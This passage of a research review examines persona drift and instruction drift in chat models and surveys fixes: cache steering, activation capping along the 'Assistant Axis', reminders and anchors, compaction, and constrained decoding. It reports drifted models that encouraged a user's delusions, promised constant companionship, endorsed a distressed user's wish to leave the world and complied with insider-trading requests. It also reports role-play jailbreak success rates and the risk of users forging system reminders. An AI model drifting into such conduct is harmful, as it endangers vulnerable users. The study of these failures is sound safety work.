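Vitenko found a much weaker cache effect, probably in part because VERS steered about 1% of tokens while Berg and Kaiser steered half the conversation. Berg and Kaiser's final question also directed the model back to the steered passages, whereas the next step in a maths solution may depend very little on what the cache holds for an earlier paragraph break. The models and vectors also differed, so the two results do not conflict.

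Berg and Kaiser deliberately limited the steering strength so that at least three quarters of the steered turns passed a coherence check. One of their control experiments does test for damage, rather than just a preference for one zone. They steered only the cache, switched steering off and asked each model to repeat an earlier passage word for word. Accuracy stayed broadly stable in five models but dropped at higher strengths in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. The passage was still in the context, unaltered, so this loss must have come through the cache.

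The experiments also complicate the search for a repair that takes less compute than recomputing the whole cache. Berg and Kaiser combined steered keys with clean values, and clean keys with steered values, in three models. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. Resetting only the keys or only the values would therefore work in some models and fail in others.

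### Other changes to the cache under fixed text

Editing the cache can also counteract the effect of the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. The researchers left the transcript unchanged but shifted the cache entries for the model's own replies about 15% towards its usual assistant character. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards. On 12 other questions, a score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

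In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept's steering vector only while the model built the cache for a fixed first turn. They removed it before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. According to Berg and Kaiser's account, some models could detect and identify the concept, and doing so depended on access to the cache. A steered cache can therefore affect a model's reports about its own state as well as its choices.

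Some cache effects are too small to change the output. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a model that had to pick a number and had already written the digit 1. The researchers took cached entries at two layers from a run in which they had altered the model's activations, and inserted them into an unaltered run. The log-probability margin in favor of 17 fell from 0.390 to 0.104, but the model still answered 17. They also inserted unaltered entries into the altered run, which tests whether a clean cache can undo the effect.

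There is little evidence on whether damage through the cache grows over time. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports a small check in which researchers edited keys and values to give a model a different persona. The persona lasted for 150 tokens, and the extra repetition stayed roughly constant. The check used only three samples from one model, and the replies were shorter than many ordinary chat answers, so it cannot rule out that the damage grows over 20 turns.

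No published study appears to have varied the text and the cache independently and measured fluency or repetition over a long conversation. The 20-turn conversations that Xenos and colleagues used would suit such a test. Researchers could stop at several points, recompute the cache from the same text without steering, and compare the next unsteered reply with one that uses the original cache. By the last few turns, the two replies might be equally bad, because repetitive text can keep even an unsteered model in a loop. The cache is more likely to make a difference in the early turns, before the text has become repetitive.

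## Limiting activations to prevent persona drift

A chat assistant can begin a conversation as a helpful professional and end it by promising to be the user's only companion, even though nobody has steered it. This gradual move away from the character that training gave the model is called persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in the activations of three models and developed activation capping to limit it. Capping changes activations only at tokens where they fall outside a set range, whereas constant steering changes them at every token it covers. The side effects of capping therefore depend partly on how far the conversation would have drifted without it.

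### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers first needed a way to measure how closely a model kept to its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, played it while still calling itself an AI, or not played it at all.

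For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers that fitted it. The result is a role vector. They averaged the model's ordinary answers in the same way, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

axis = average of ordinary answers − average of the fully in-character role vectors

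Every layer has its own axis. A high projection onto it means the model is close to its usual Assistant character, and a low one means it is closer to playing some other role.

The axis also matches the main way the roles differ. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the first direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was only 3% of the range from one end of this direction, but much nearer the middle on the next nine. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the first direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model.

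Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When a system prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

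### Drift over 15 turns

Lu and colleagues then let the models talk without any intervention while another model played the user. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four kinds, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the experiment with three simulated users (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) in case the habits of one affected the result.

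All three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in coding conversations, but they moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

These users may have caused more drift than real ones would. They had instructions to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" and not to be polite, although a person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The averages for late turns also cover only the conversations that lasted that long, so part of a curve's slope could come from shorter conversations dropping out.

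Drift matters mainly because a model that has drifted may behave harmfully. In a separate two-turn test, the researchers asked a model to play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39–0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies at the Assistant end. However, the role instruction was still in the context at the second turn, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. The choice of role also mattered, since angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant but demons gave more harmful answers.

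### The capping rule

Activation capping replaces a token's activation *h* at a given layer as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v*·min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of *h* onto it, and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets τ as the lower limit of the projection.

Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 4, as in the earlier steering example, where a token with the activation (3, −1) had a projection of 1. The difference from the threshold is 1 − 4 = −3, which is less than 0, so the software subtracts −3*v*, which is the same as adding (1.8, 2.4). The new activation is (4.8, 1.4), and its projection is 4. For a token with a projection of 6, the difference is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the software leaves the activation unchanged.

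Constant steering strong enough to raise the first token from 1 to 4 would also raise the second from 6 to 9. In a reply where one token in ten has a projection of 1 and the rest have 6, constant steering adds 30 units for every ten tokens, while capping adds 3. If the whole reply is in range, capping adds nothing, so in the simple model of accumulation that turn adds no side effect.

The selective methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also leave tokens above a threshold unchanged, but they move the others towards or past a trait's typical level. Capping moves a token only as far as the threshold, so a token just below it hardly changes.

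In practice, capping changes more tokens than the example suggests. To set τ, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 answers, some in the ordinary persona and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving ability. That value is close to the average projection of an ordinary Assistant reply. Many tokens in normal replies must therefore fall below the threshold, and the cap changes those too, though usually by less than it changes the tokens of a badly drifted reply.

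The researchers had to cap activations in several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best setting covered layers 46 to 53 out of 64 for Qwen and layers 56 to 71 out of 80 for Llama.

### Harm and ability in single replies

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts, each combining an instruction to play a harmful character with a harmful question. Without capping, 65–89% of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without the role-play. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 80% to about 32%, so many of these prompts would still work.

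The researchers looked for side effects with four tests of ability:

| Test | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School maths | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. At the best settings, overall performance did not fall, and some settings slightly improved some scores. They chose those settings by comparing many combinations of layers and thresholds on the same tests, so the results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The tests also use separate questions, so they cannot detect a small loss that builds up from turn to turn.

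### Replaying conversations that went wrong

The evidence on capping over many turns comes from case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from conversations in which a model had behaved badly, this time capping activations at every token.

In one conversation, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Unsteered Qwen encouraged this, even after the user mentioned that family members were worried. The capped model was more cautious about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The unsteered model promised to be with the user forever and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped model remained supportive but suggested contact with others. In a third conversation, unsteered Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish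 to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the same messages as signs of serious distress.

In a fourth conversation, the first message assigned Qwen the role of a broker of insider information. With its activations capped, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives.

In these case studies, Lu and colleagues read the projections at the middle layer, which is layer 32 in Qwen. The cap acts only from layer 46 onwards, so it can affect layer 32 only by changing the words the model writes. If the researchers measured the capped runs in the same way, the higher projections in those runs must come from different text rather than from the cap directly raising the measured values.

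But the replays kept the user's messages fixed. In the original conversations, users became more extreme partly in response to what the model said, so the capped model received escalating messages that it had done nothing to encourage. A real user might have calmed down after a more measured reply, so the replays may understate the benefit. A user who wanted the devoted companion back might instead have pushed harder, and the replays did not test the cap against that. Lu and colleagues found that the fixed messages did not badly disrupt the flow of the conversations.

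The replays also don't separate two possible benefits of capping. It acts on the current reply, and it gives the model a history of better-behaved replies to continue from. Switching the cap off for the last turn would help to separate them. If the model's reply stayed measured, the earlier capped replies, or their entries in the attention cache, would be contributing to the effect.

A handful of conversations is too few to establish how often capping fails. These conversations were also used to confirm the choice of settings, so they were not fresh tests. The researchers compared harmful behaviour and positions on the axis, which does not show whether capped replies become more repetitive or less varied over 15 turns.

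### Does drift build up inside the model?

When the projection falls turn after turn, drift seems to build up, with each reply taking the model a little further from its usual character. Lu and colleagues tested this with about 15,000 user messages for each model. They used regression to predict each reply's projection onto the axis from an embedding of the user message before it.

The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation (R²) in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers concluded that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent user message and much less on its previous position.

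In the regression, the latest message predicted the model's position well but the change in position poorly, which is evidence against a simple build-up. If the carry-over were 1, each message would push the model from wherever it already was, and its position would be the sum of all the pushes so far. The latest message should then predict the change well and, unless the messages were all much alike, the position poorly.

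A model with no carry-over at all could produce figures like these. Suppose the latest message accounts for a share *V* of the variation in position, and the remaining share *N* is noise that differs from turn to turn. Let *r* be the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages, which is positive because people tend to stay on a subject. If the effects are linear, the latest message accounts for this share of the variation in the change:

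(1 − *r*)²·*V* / (2(1 − *r*)·*V* + 2*N*)

With *V* = 0.65, *N* = 0.35 and *r* = 0.5, the share is 0.1625 / 1.35, or about 12%, which is close to the 10% that Lu and colleagues found.

However, the regression does not rule out carry-over. A message about grief almost certainly comes from a therapy-like conversation, and those conversations had low projections. The message's embedding could therefore predict a low projection partly because it indicates the kind of conversation, regardless of how the message itself affected the model.

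Drift can also pass from one turn to the next through the user's messages. If a model tells a lonely user that it will always be there, the user's next message is likely to be more intimate, which draws the model further from its usual character. A regression attributes this further drift to the latest message, even though the model's own earlier reply helped to produce that message. This carry-over can occur in a free-running conversation but not in a scripted one.

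The insider-trading conversation shows that drift can fade. Without capping, Qwen's projection dropped when it took on the role and began to fulfil unethical requests. The projection rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and fell when the user asked about the character's background. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant range. Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. The in-character replies still in its context were not enough to keep it in the role once the user's messages changed.

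Lu and colleagues describe this return as evidence of an Assistant attractor. Ko and Geiping also connect persona drift with the attractor states that appear when models talk to each other. On that view, a model's usual character is one of several styles it can settle into, and the user's messages help determine which one.

A more direct test of carry-over is to ask the same question after different conversation histories. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with long coding sessions and found a shift in tone that appeared early and then did not grow. Since the question was the same each time, the earlier conversation must have affected the tone.

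### Later work on the axis

Ding and colleagues also used the published Assistant Axis to try to reverse that shift. They gave Qwen 3 32B part of a coding session and added a constant vector at layer 32, at three strengths. The projection rose back towards its normal level, but a judge's score for Assistant-like tone fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The projection was bound to rise because the steering added to it directly, so a company that monitored only the projection would have concluded that the drift was gone.

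The experiment applied constant steering at one layer, so it does not directly test capping at eight later layers. The score also included fairly harmless behaviour, such as naming a favourite programming language, and the researchers did not separately check whether steering made the replies less fluent. Still, the experiment shows that moving a model back along the axis does not necessarily restore its behaviour.

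The axis has been reproduced closely in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. In their tests across nine languages, steering towards the Assistant end at the strongest setting reduced the share of harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51% to 23%.

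The threshold transfers less well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues built separate axes for 30 other languages, whose similarity to the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. When they averaged over layers 46 to 53, only the model's ordinary replies in English were above the English threshold. A cap set in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in every other language they tested, and would generally alter them most in languages with little text on the web.

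For a Swahili speaker, such a cap would work much like constant steering, because it would be active at every turn whether or not the model had drifted. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but did not run capped conversations, so the size of any side effects is unknown. They suggest engineers may need to set a separate threshold for each language.

Clamping may also make a model more likely to repeat itself. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) tested a clamp on a direction other than the Assistant Axis, one linked to reasoning that appears in a model's answers even when its thinking mode is off. Across 15 model versions, an average of 14.7% of outputs looped without an intervention. Constant steering, which subtracts a fixed vector, raised the figure to 21.7%, and the clamp raised it to 24.5%. These outputs were long single answers, averaging around 9,000 tokens, and nobody has reported the same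 effect for the Assistant Axis.

A cap can also limit the damage from other steering. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers steered a model and set a floor for how closely its activations had to match a direction for coherent English. When the match fell below the floor, the cap pulled the activation back. They set the floor by comparing activations from coherent descriptions of a concept with those from text in which the model acted the concept out. Such a floor might slow the loss of fluency that Xenos and colleagues saw over 20 turns, but confirming this would require a test of that length.

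No published study appears to have tested capping with users who respond to the capped model's own replies. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), an online demonstration, already lets visitors chat with the ordinary and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Researchers could rerun the therapy-like conversations with the simulated user replying to each version separately, and score harm, repetition and coherence at every turn. They could also include coding conversations, where the model hardly drifts, to measure the cap's side effects when it has little to correct.

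## Reminding a model of its instructions or persona

Capping activations requires access to a model's internals. Repeating the instructions or persona description later in the conversation is simpler and requires only control of the input. The repeated text is itself an intervention and can have side effects, such as the miscounts in Serval's ledger test.

The effect of a reminder also depends on whether the software keeps it in the conversation history. If it does, every copy stays in the model's input, and a 200-token reminder added at each of 50 turns takes up 10,000 tokens by the end. If the software deletes the reminder after one reply, it can affect later turns only through that reply.

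### Instruction drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of instruction drift, in which a model obeys an early instruction less as the conversation grows. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." For each round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. The test questions never entered the real conversation, so they could not affect later rounds.

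Across 200 conversations, average obedience fell significantly within the eight rounds. The model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which could reach it only through the other copy's messages.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured the share of attention that one head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They suggest that this loss of attention contributes to the drift, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

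Li and colleagues then tried repeating the system prompt before user messages, along with two methods that strengthen the prompt's influence inside the model or on its word probabilities. Repetition worked especially well in the later rounds. But all three methods lowered the model's score on unrelated MMLU questions asked partway through the conversation, and stronger versions generally lowered it more. The researchers asked these questions at only one point, so the test does not show whether the loss grows as the conversation continues. The models are also several generations old.

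### Reminders and the estimated plateau

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders on two tasks. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage at each of eight turns as three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user asked for things that conflicted with these rules, such as a personal anecdote. The software restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The tested models played shoppers and airline passengers with fixed goals, and the software restated their goals at turns 4 and 7.

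Their measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, GPT-4.1:

divergence = Σ *q*(*y*)·ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability for a token *y*, and *p*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's. If the tested model gives two words 50% each and GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

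On τ-bench, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6–12% in the three tested models. A judge model rated how well each simulated customer kept to its profile and goal, and the average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5 with reminders. This is reasonable evidence that reminders help over a conversation of about ten turns.

The claim that drift levels off rests largely on the lines they fitted to the turn-to-turn changes:

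| Model | Reminders | Slope of the line | Estimated plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |

Dongre and colleagues highlight the fall in the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model rose. These figures probably come from the rewriting task, since the averages on τ-bench were all below 7.

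### Does drift really level off?

Random noise alone produces negative slopes, which Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the model back after it has drifted. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw with variance σ². A high value will usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower. The covariance between the current value and the next change is −σ², so the slope is −σ²/σ² = −1. The change itself has variance 2σ², so the fitted line explains half of its variation.

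Without reminders, Llama-3.1-70B has a slope of −1.05, with 49% of the variation explained, which is almost exactly what noise would give. In the simple model of accumulation, a slope of −1 means zero carry-over. On that reading, one turn's divergence has no effect on the next, so nothing is pulling the model back.

Noise can also hide a steady rise. Suppose the divergence grows by 0.5 at every turn, with no limit, and each measurement includes noise with a standard deviation of 3. The turn numbers 1 to 7 have a variance of 4, so over eight turns the expected slope is roughly

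−3² / (3² + 4 × 0.5²) = −0.9

The method would then report a plateau about half a point above the average measurement, although no plateau exists.

The fits also rest on very little data. All six reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven data points, so the researchers probably fitted each line to the seven turn-to-turn changes in a single eight-turn curve. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be close to zero, and the paper reports a value below 0.05 in one place, but the fitted plateau is 1.8.

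The slope of −2.44 used to calculate the figure of 17.6 also implies a carry-over of −1.44, so a deviation of 1 point from the plateau would become −1.4 at the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0. A conversation that followed this rule would swing more and more widely instead of settling at 17.6.

The printed bound on drift also fails when reminders outweigh noise. It is

|*D*(t) − *D*\*| ≤ λ^t·|*D*(0) − *D*\*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

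where *D*(t) is the divergence, *D*\* is the plateau, λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ is the average effect of the reminders. If δ is larger than ε, the last term is negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ = 2 and a starting distance of 8, the bound is 2 after one turn, 0 after two and −1 after three. But a distance cannot be negative.

A consistent version would use ε/(1 − λ) as the margin for noise and treat reminders as shifting the plateau. In the simple model, a reminder that reduces the deviation by δ every turn lowers the plateau by δ/(1 − g), whether or not δ exceeds the noise.

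Using GPT-4.1 as the reference also limits the result, because it reads the tested model's earlier replies as well as the original goal. If those replies draw both models towards an informal style, both can move away from the instruction while the divergence between them stays flat.

A small, informal experiment with 26 conversations on Llama-3.1-70B suggests that drift can be sudden. The model broke its instruction in 21 of them, and in 20 of those the change was abrupt, most often around turn 10. One instruction was never to use contractions, which a single "don't" breaks, so some of the abruptness comes from how failures were measured. In the safety conversations, the user was also trying to make the model fail.

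Sudden breaks in individual conversations could produce the decline that Li and colleagues measured, because averaging smooths them out. If, at each turn, a tenth of the conversations that still follow the instruction stop following it, average obedience falls to 90%, 81% and then 73%, even though no single conversation declines gradually. A plateau in the average could likewise combine conversations that have failed completely with others that still follow the instruction.

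### When to remind a model, and what to write

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed comparison of reminders. They had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest stretch of text, for a total score from 0 to 54.

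Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared this with reminders sent after messages 8, 16 and 24, and with reminders sent when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. A short reminder told the model to remember its persona, while a full one repeated the whole description. In a fifth condition, another model read the symptom ratings and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had become too weak or too strong.

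| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | Triggered | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggered reminders had no clear overall advantage, even though the model typically received four or five of them instead of three. Leins and colleagues suggest that they come too late, because the software reacts only after the model has drifted. The wording mattered more than the timing. The full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, and the specific instructions worked far better than either.

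The 87% covers only the period after message 8, when reminders could first have an effect. By then, the score without reminders had fallen by about 8 of the 20 points it would eventually lose. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7 (about 61%). Giving the first reminder earlier might therefore help.

The specific instructions also had a scoring advantage because the model that wrote them was given the same 18 ratings that made up the final score, so the instructions could target exactly what the judges would rate. A high score does not show that the student sounded natural. This method also needs the most resources, because it requires repeated ratings from the judges and another model to write the instructions.

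Part of the decline may be normal rather than a result of forgetting the persona. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four messages, so they could miss the earlier mention. A comparison with real students would show how much of the decline is normal.

Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after the student's next reply. The reminder's effect faded quickly, so one reply in character was not enough to keep the model in character. On the fixed schedule with the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by 5.2 when none did. The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the difference.

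### An anchor that stays in the context

Ding and colleagues tested whether a reminder kept in the context would remedy the early shift in tone they had found in *ContextEcho*. At different points in a real coding session, they asked the model questions such as "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the tone of an assistant without personal preferences. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

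They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Even among Claude models, the gap ranged from none in Opus 4.1 to 0.83 in Haiku 4.5. Claude had written the session's replies, so for other companies' models the test measures how readily they pick up another model's tone.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. In a larger test on 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 points, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The evidence for a shift is stronger in some other models, such as Qwen3-32B, which showed a gap in all 57 sessions.

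Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the shift by inserting an "anchor" of about 78 tokens, which combined a statement that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences with an example of a one-line answer to a coding request. On ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Anchors with the same structure but unrelated content, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the improvement came from the interruption. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session and once just before the question, worked at least as well as the anchor, with a score of 2.99.

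The anchor did more than undo the drift. Claude Opus 4.1 had not drifted, scoring 0.88 after the filler and 0.93 after the real session, but it scored 2.77 with the anchor. The anchor included a statement that the model had no preferences, shortly before a question about its preferences, and the model answered accordingly. An engineer trying only to restore the original tone would have overshot it by a wide margin.

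About 100 messages later, answers still scored near the maximum for tone, and repeating the anchor every 30 messages made little difference. By contrast, Leins and colleagues found that the effect of their reminders faded quickly after deletion. The two studies differ in many other ways, but keeping a reminder in the context probably helps its effect last.

However, retention alone does not make a reminder's effects last. When Ding and colleagues restated the session's original goal instead of using the anchor, the effect on tone faded. The anchor's effect on formatting also faded. It initially raised the share of replies that followed a strict output format from 82% to 95%, but the share had fallen to 85% about 100 messages later. The effects of a single reminder can therefore carry over to different degrees.

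### Why compaction does not reset the drift

Long coding sessions often fill the context. The software then uses compaction, which replaces much of the history with a shorter version. One might expect this to reset the drift, since it removes many of the replies that could be causing it.

Ding and colleagues compared answers before and after 169 compactions and found that the gap shrank by an average of only 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02. The average gap in these sessions was about 0.17, so compaction did not remove it, though the interval is consistent with a reduction of up to about two fifths. In the session used for all 23 models, they followed four Claude models through the first five compactions, and the drift increased about as often as it decreased.

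A likely explanation comes from another of their tests, in which shuffled text from the same session, and text from unrelated sessions, shifted the tone about as much as the original history did. The shift therefore does not depend on particular replies, and a compacted history may sustain it simply by still reading like a coding session. This makes replacing a history with a summary an unreliable way to remove an unwanted tone, even if it helps with other problems.

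### The long-conversation reminder in Claude

Anthropic's Claude apps use a "long_conversation_reminder" to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations, according to *System Prompts*, the page where Anthropic publishes the apps' standing instructions. Anthropic adds the reminder to the end of the user's message, and Claude should follow it where relevant and otherwise continue normally. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a similar description. Neither passage states the reminder's wording, how long a conversation must be before it appears, or whether it stays in the history.

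Adding text to the user's message creates a security problem because a user can imitate a message from Anthropic. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore tells the model to be cautious about such text if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with the model's values. It also states that Anthropic will never send reminders that loosen the model's restrictions.

Developers who build on Claude have a more direct option. According to documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a system message immediately after a user's message. Developers can therefore add updated instructions late in a long conversation without putting them in a user message.

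Reports of the Claude reminder's side effects come from users. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders*, a web page partly written in the voice of an AI companion, gives a site co-founder's account of a 2025 incident in which Claude suddenly dropped its companion character during an emotional conversation, treated part of the relationship as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. The page attributes this to the reminder and says that Anthropic softened it after a petition. Anthropic's published prompts do not confirm either claim.

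A change of tone like this could also have other causes. In every app conversation, the Opus 4.7 prompt instructs the model to share its concerns if a user seems to be losing touch with reality. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell whether this instruction, the reminder or the conversation itself changed the tone. Researchers could test a reminder's effect by running the same long conversation through Anthropic's developer interface with and without a reminder at the end of the last message.

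## Restricting output to a required format

A model may break an instruction even after a reminder. When another program reads the output, one formatting error can make the whole reply useless. For example, an order system that requires JSON may reject a reply with a missing bracket. Developers often prevent such errors with constrained decoding, which makes it impossible for the model to break the required format.

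While the model writes, a parser uses the text so far to work out which tokens could come next in a valid reply. The software sets the probability of all invalid tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It does this at every token, so side effects can occur at hundreds of points in one long reply.

### How far the mask changes the probabilities

Suppose the format permits only two next tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Their sum is the permitted mass, α, which in this case is 0.5. Dividing both probabilities by α gives 0.6 and 0.4. In general, the probability of a permitted token rises from *p*(*y*) to

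*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / α

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used for drift. The ratio *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) is 1/α for every permitted token, and the values of *q*(*y*) add up to 1, so

distortion = Σ *q*(*y*)·ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)) = ln(1/α) = −ln α

The distortion is zero if the model would always have kept to the format anyway (α = 1), 0.69 nats if α is 0.5, and 4.6 nats if α is 0.01. Nats are the unit used with natural logarithms.

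These distortions add up within a reply because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The total distortion is the sum of −ln α over all the tokens, averaged over the constrained model's replies. If α is 0.5 at each of 100 tokens, the total is 100 × 0.693, or about 69 nats.

A large total does not necessarily mean a worse answer. If α is 0.5 at every step, whatever the model has written so far, the mask multiplies the probability of every valid 100-token reply by 2^100, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The total of 69 nats then measures only how unlikely the model was to follow the format without the mask. The mask changes the relative probabilities of valid replies only when α differs between them.

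The total may also come from a few tokens. A model that rarely opens a reply with a bracket may follow the format easily once the bracket is there. If α is 0.01 at the first token and 0.99 at the other 99, the total is only 5.6 nats. But in an example from Reddy and colleagues, α was near zero for the early tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout.

### A valid string that becomes too likely

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The format accepts all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0 (00000), so 17 strings are valid. If the model's preferences among them stayed the same, each would have a probability of 1/17.

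Masking instead gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2. A valid string can start with either digit, so the mask permits both at the first step, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask permits only zeros.

| String | No constraint | Valid strings only, same preferences | Masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
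| Each of the other 15 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The values of α explain the difference. For 00000, α is 0.5 at each of the last four steps, which adds up to 2.8 nats. For strings that start with 1, α is always 1, so there is no distortion. The mask allows the first 0 because one valid string begins that way, but it doesn't account for how few do.

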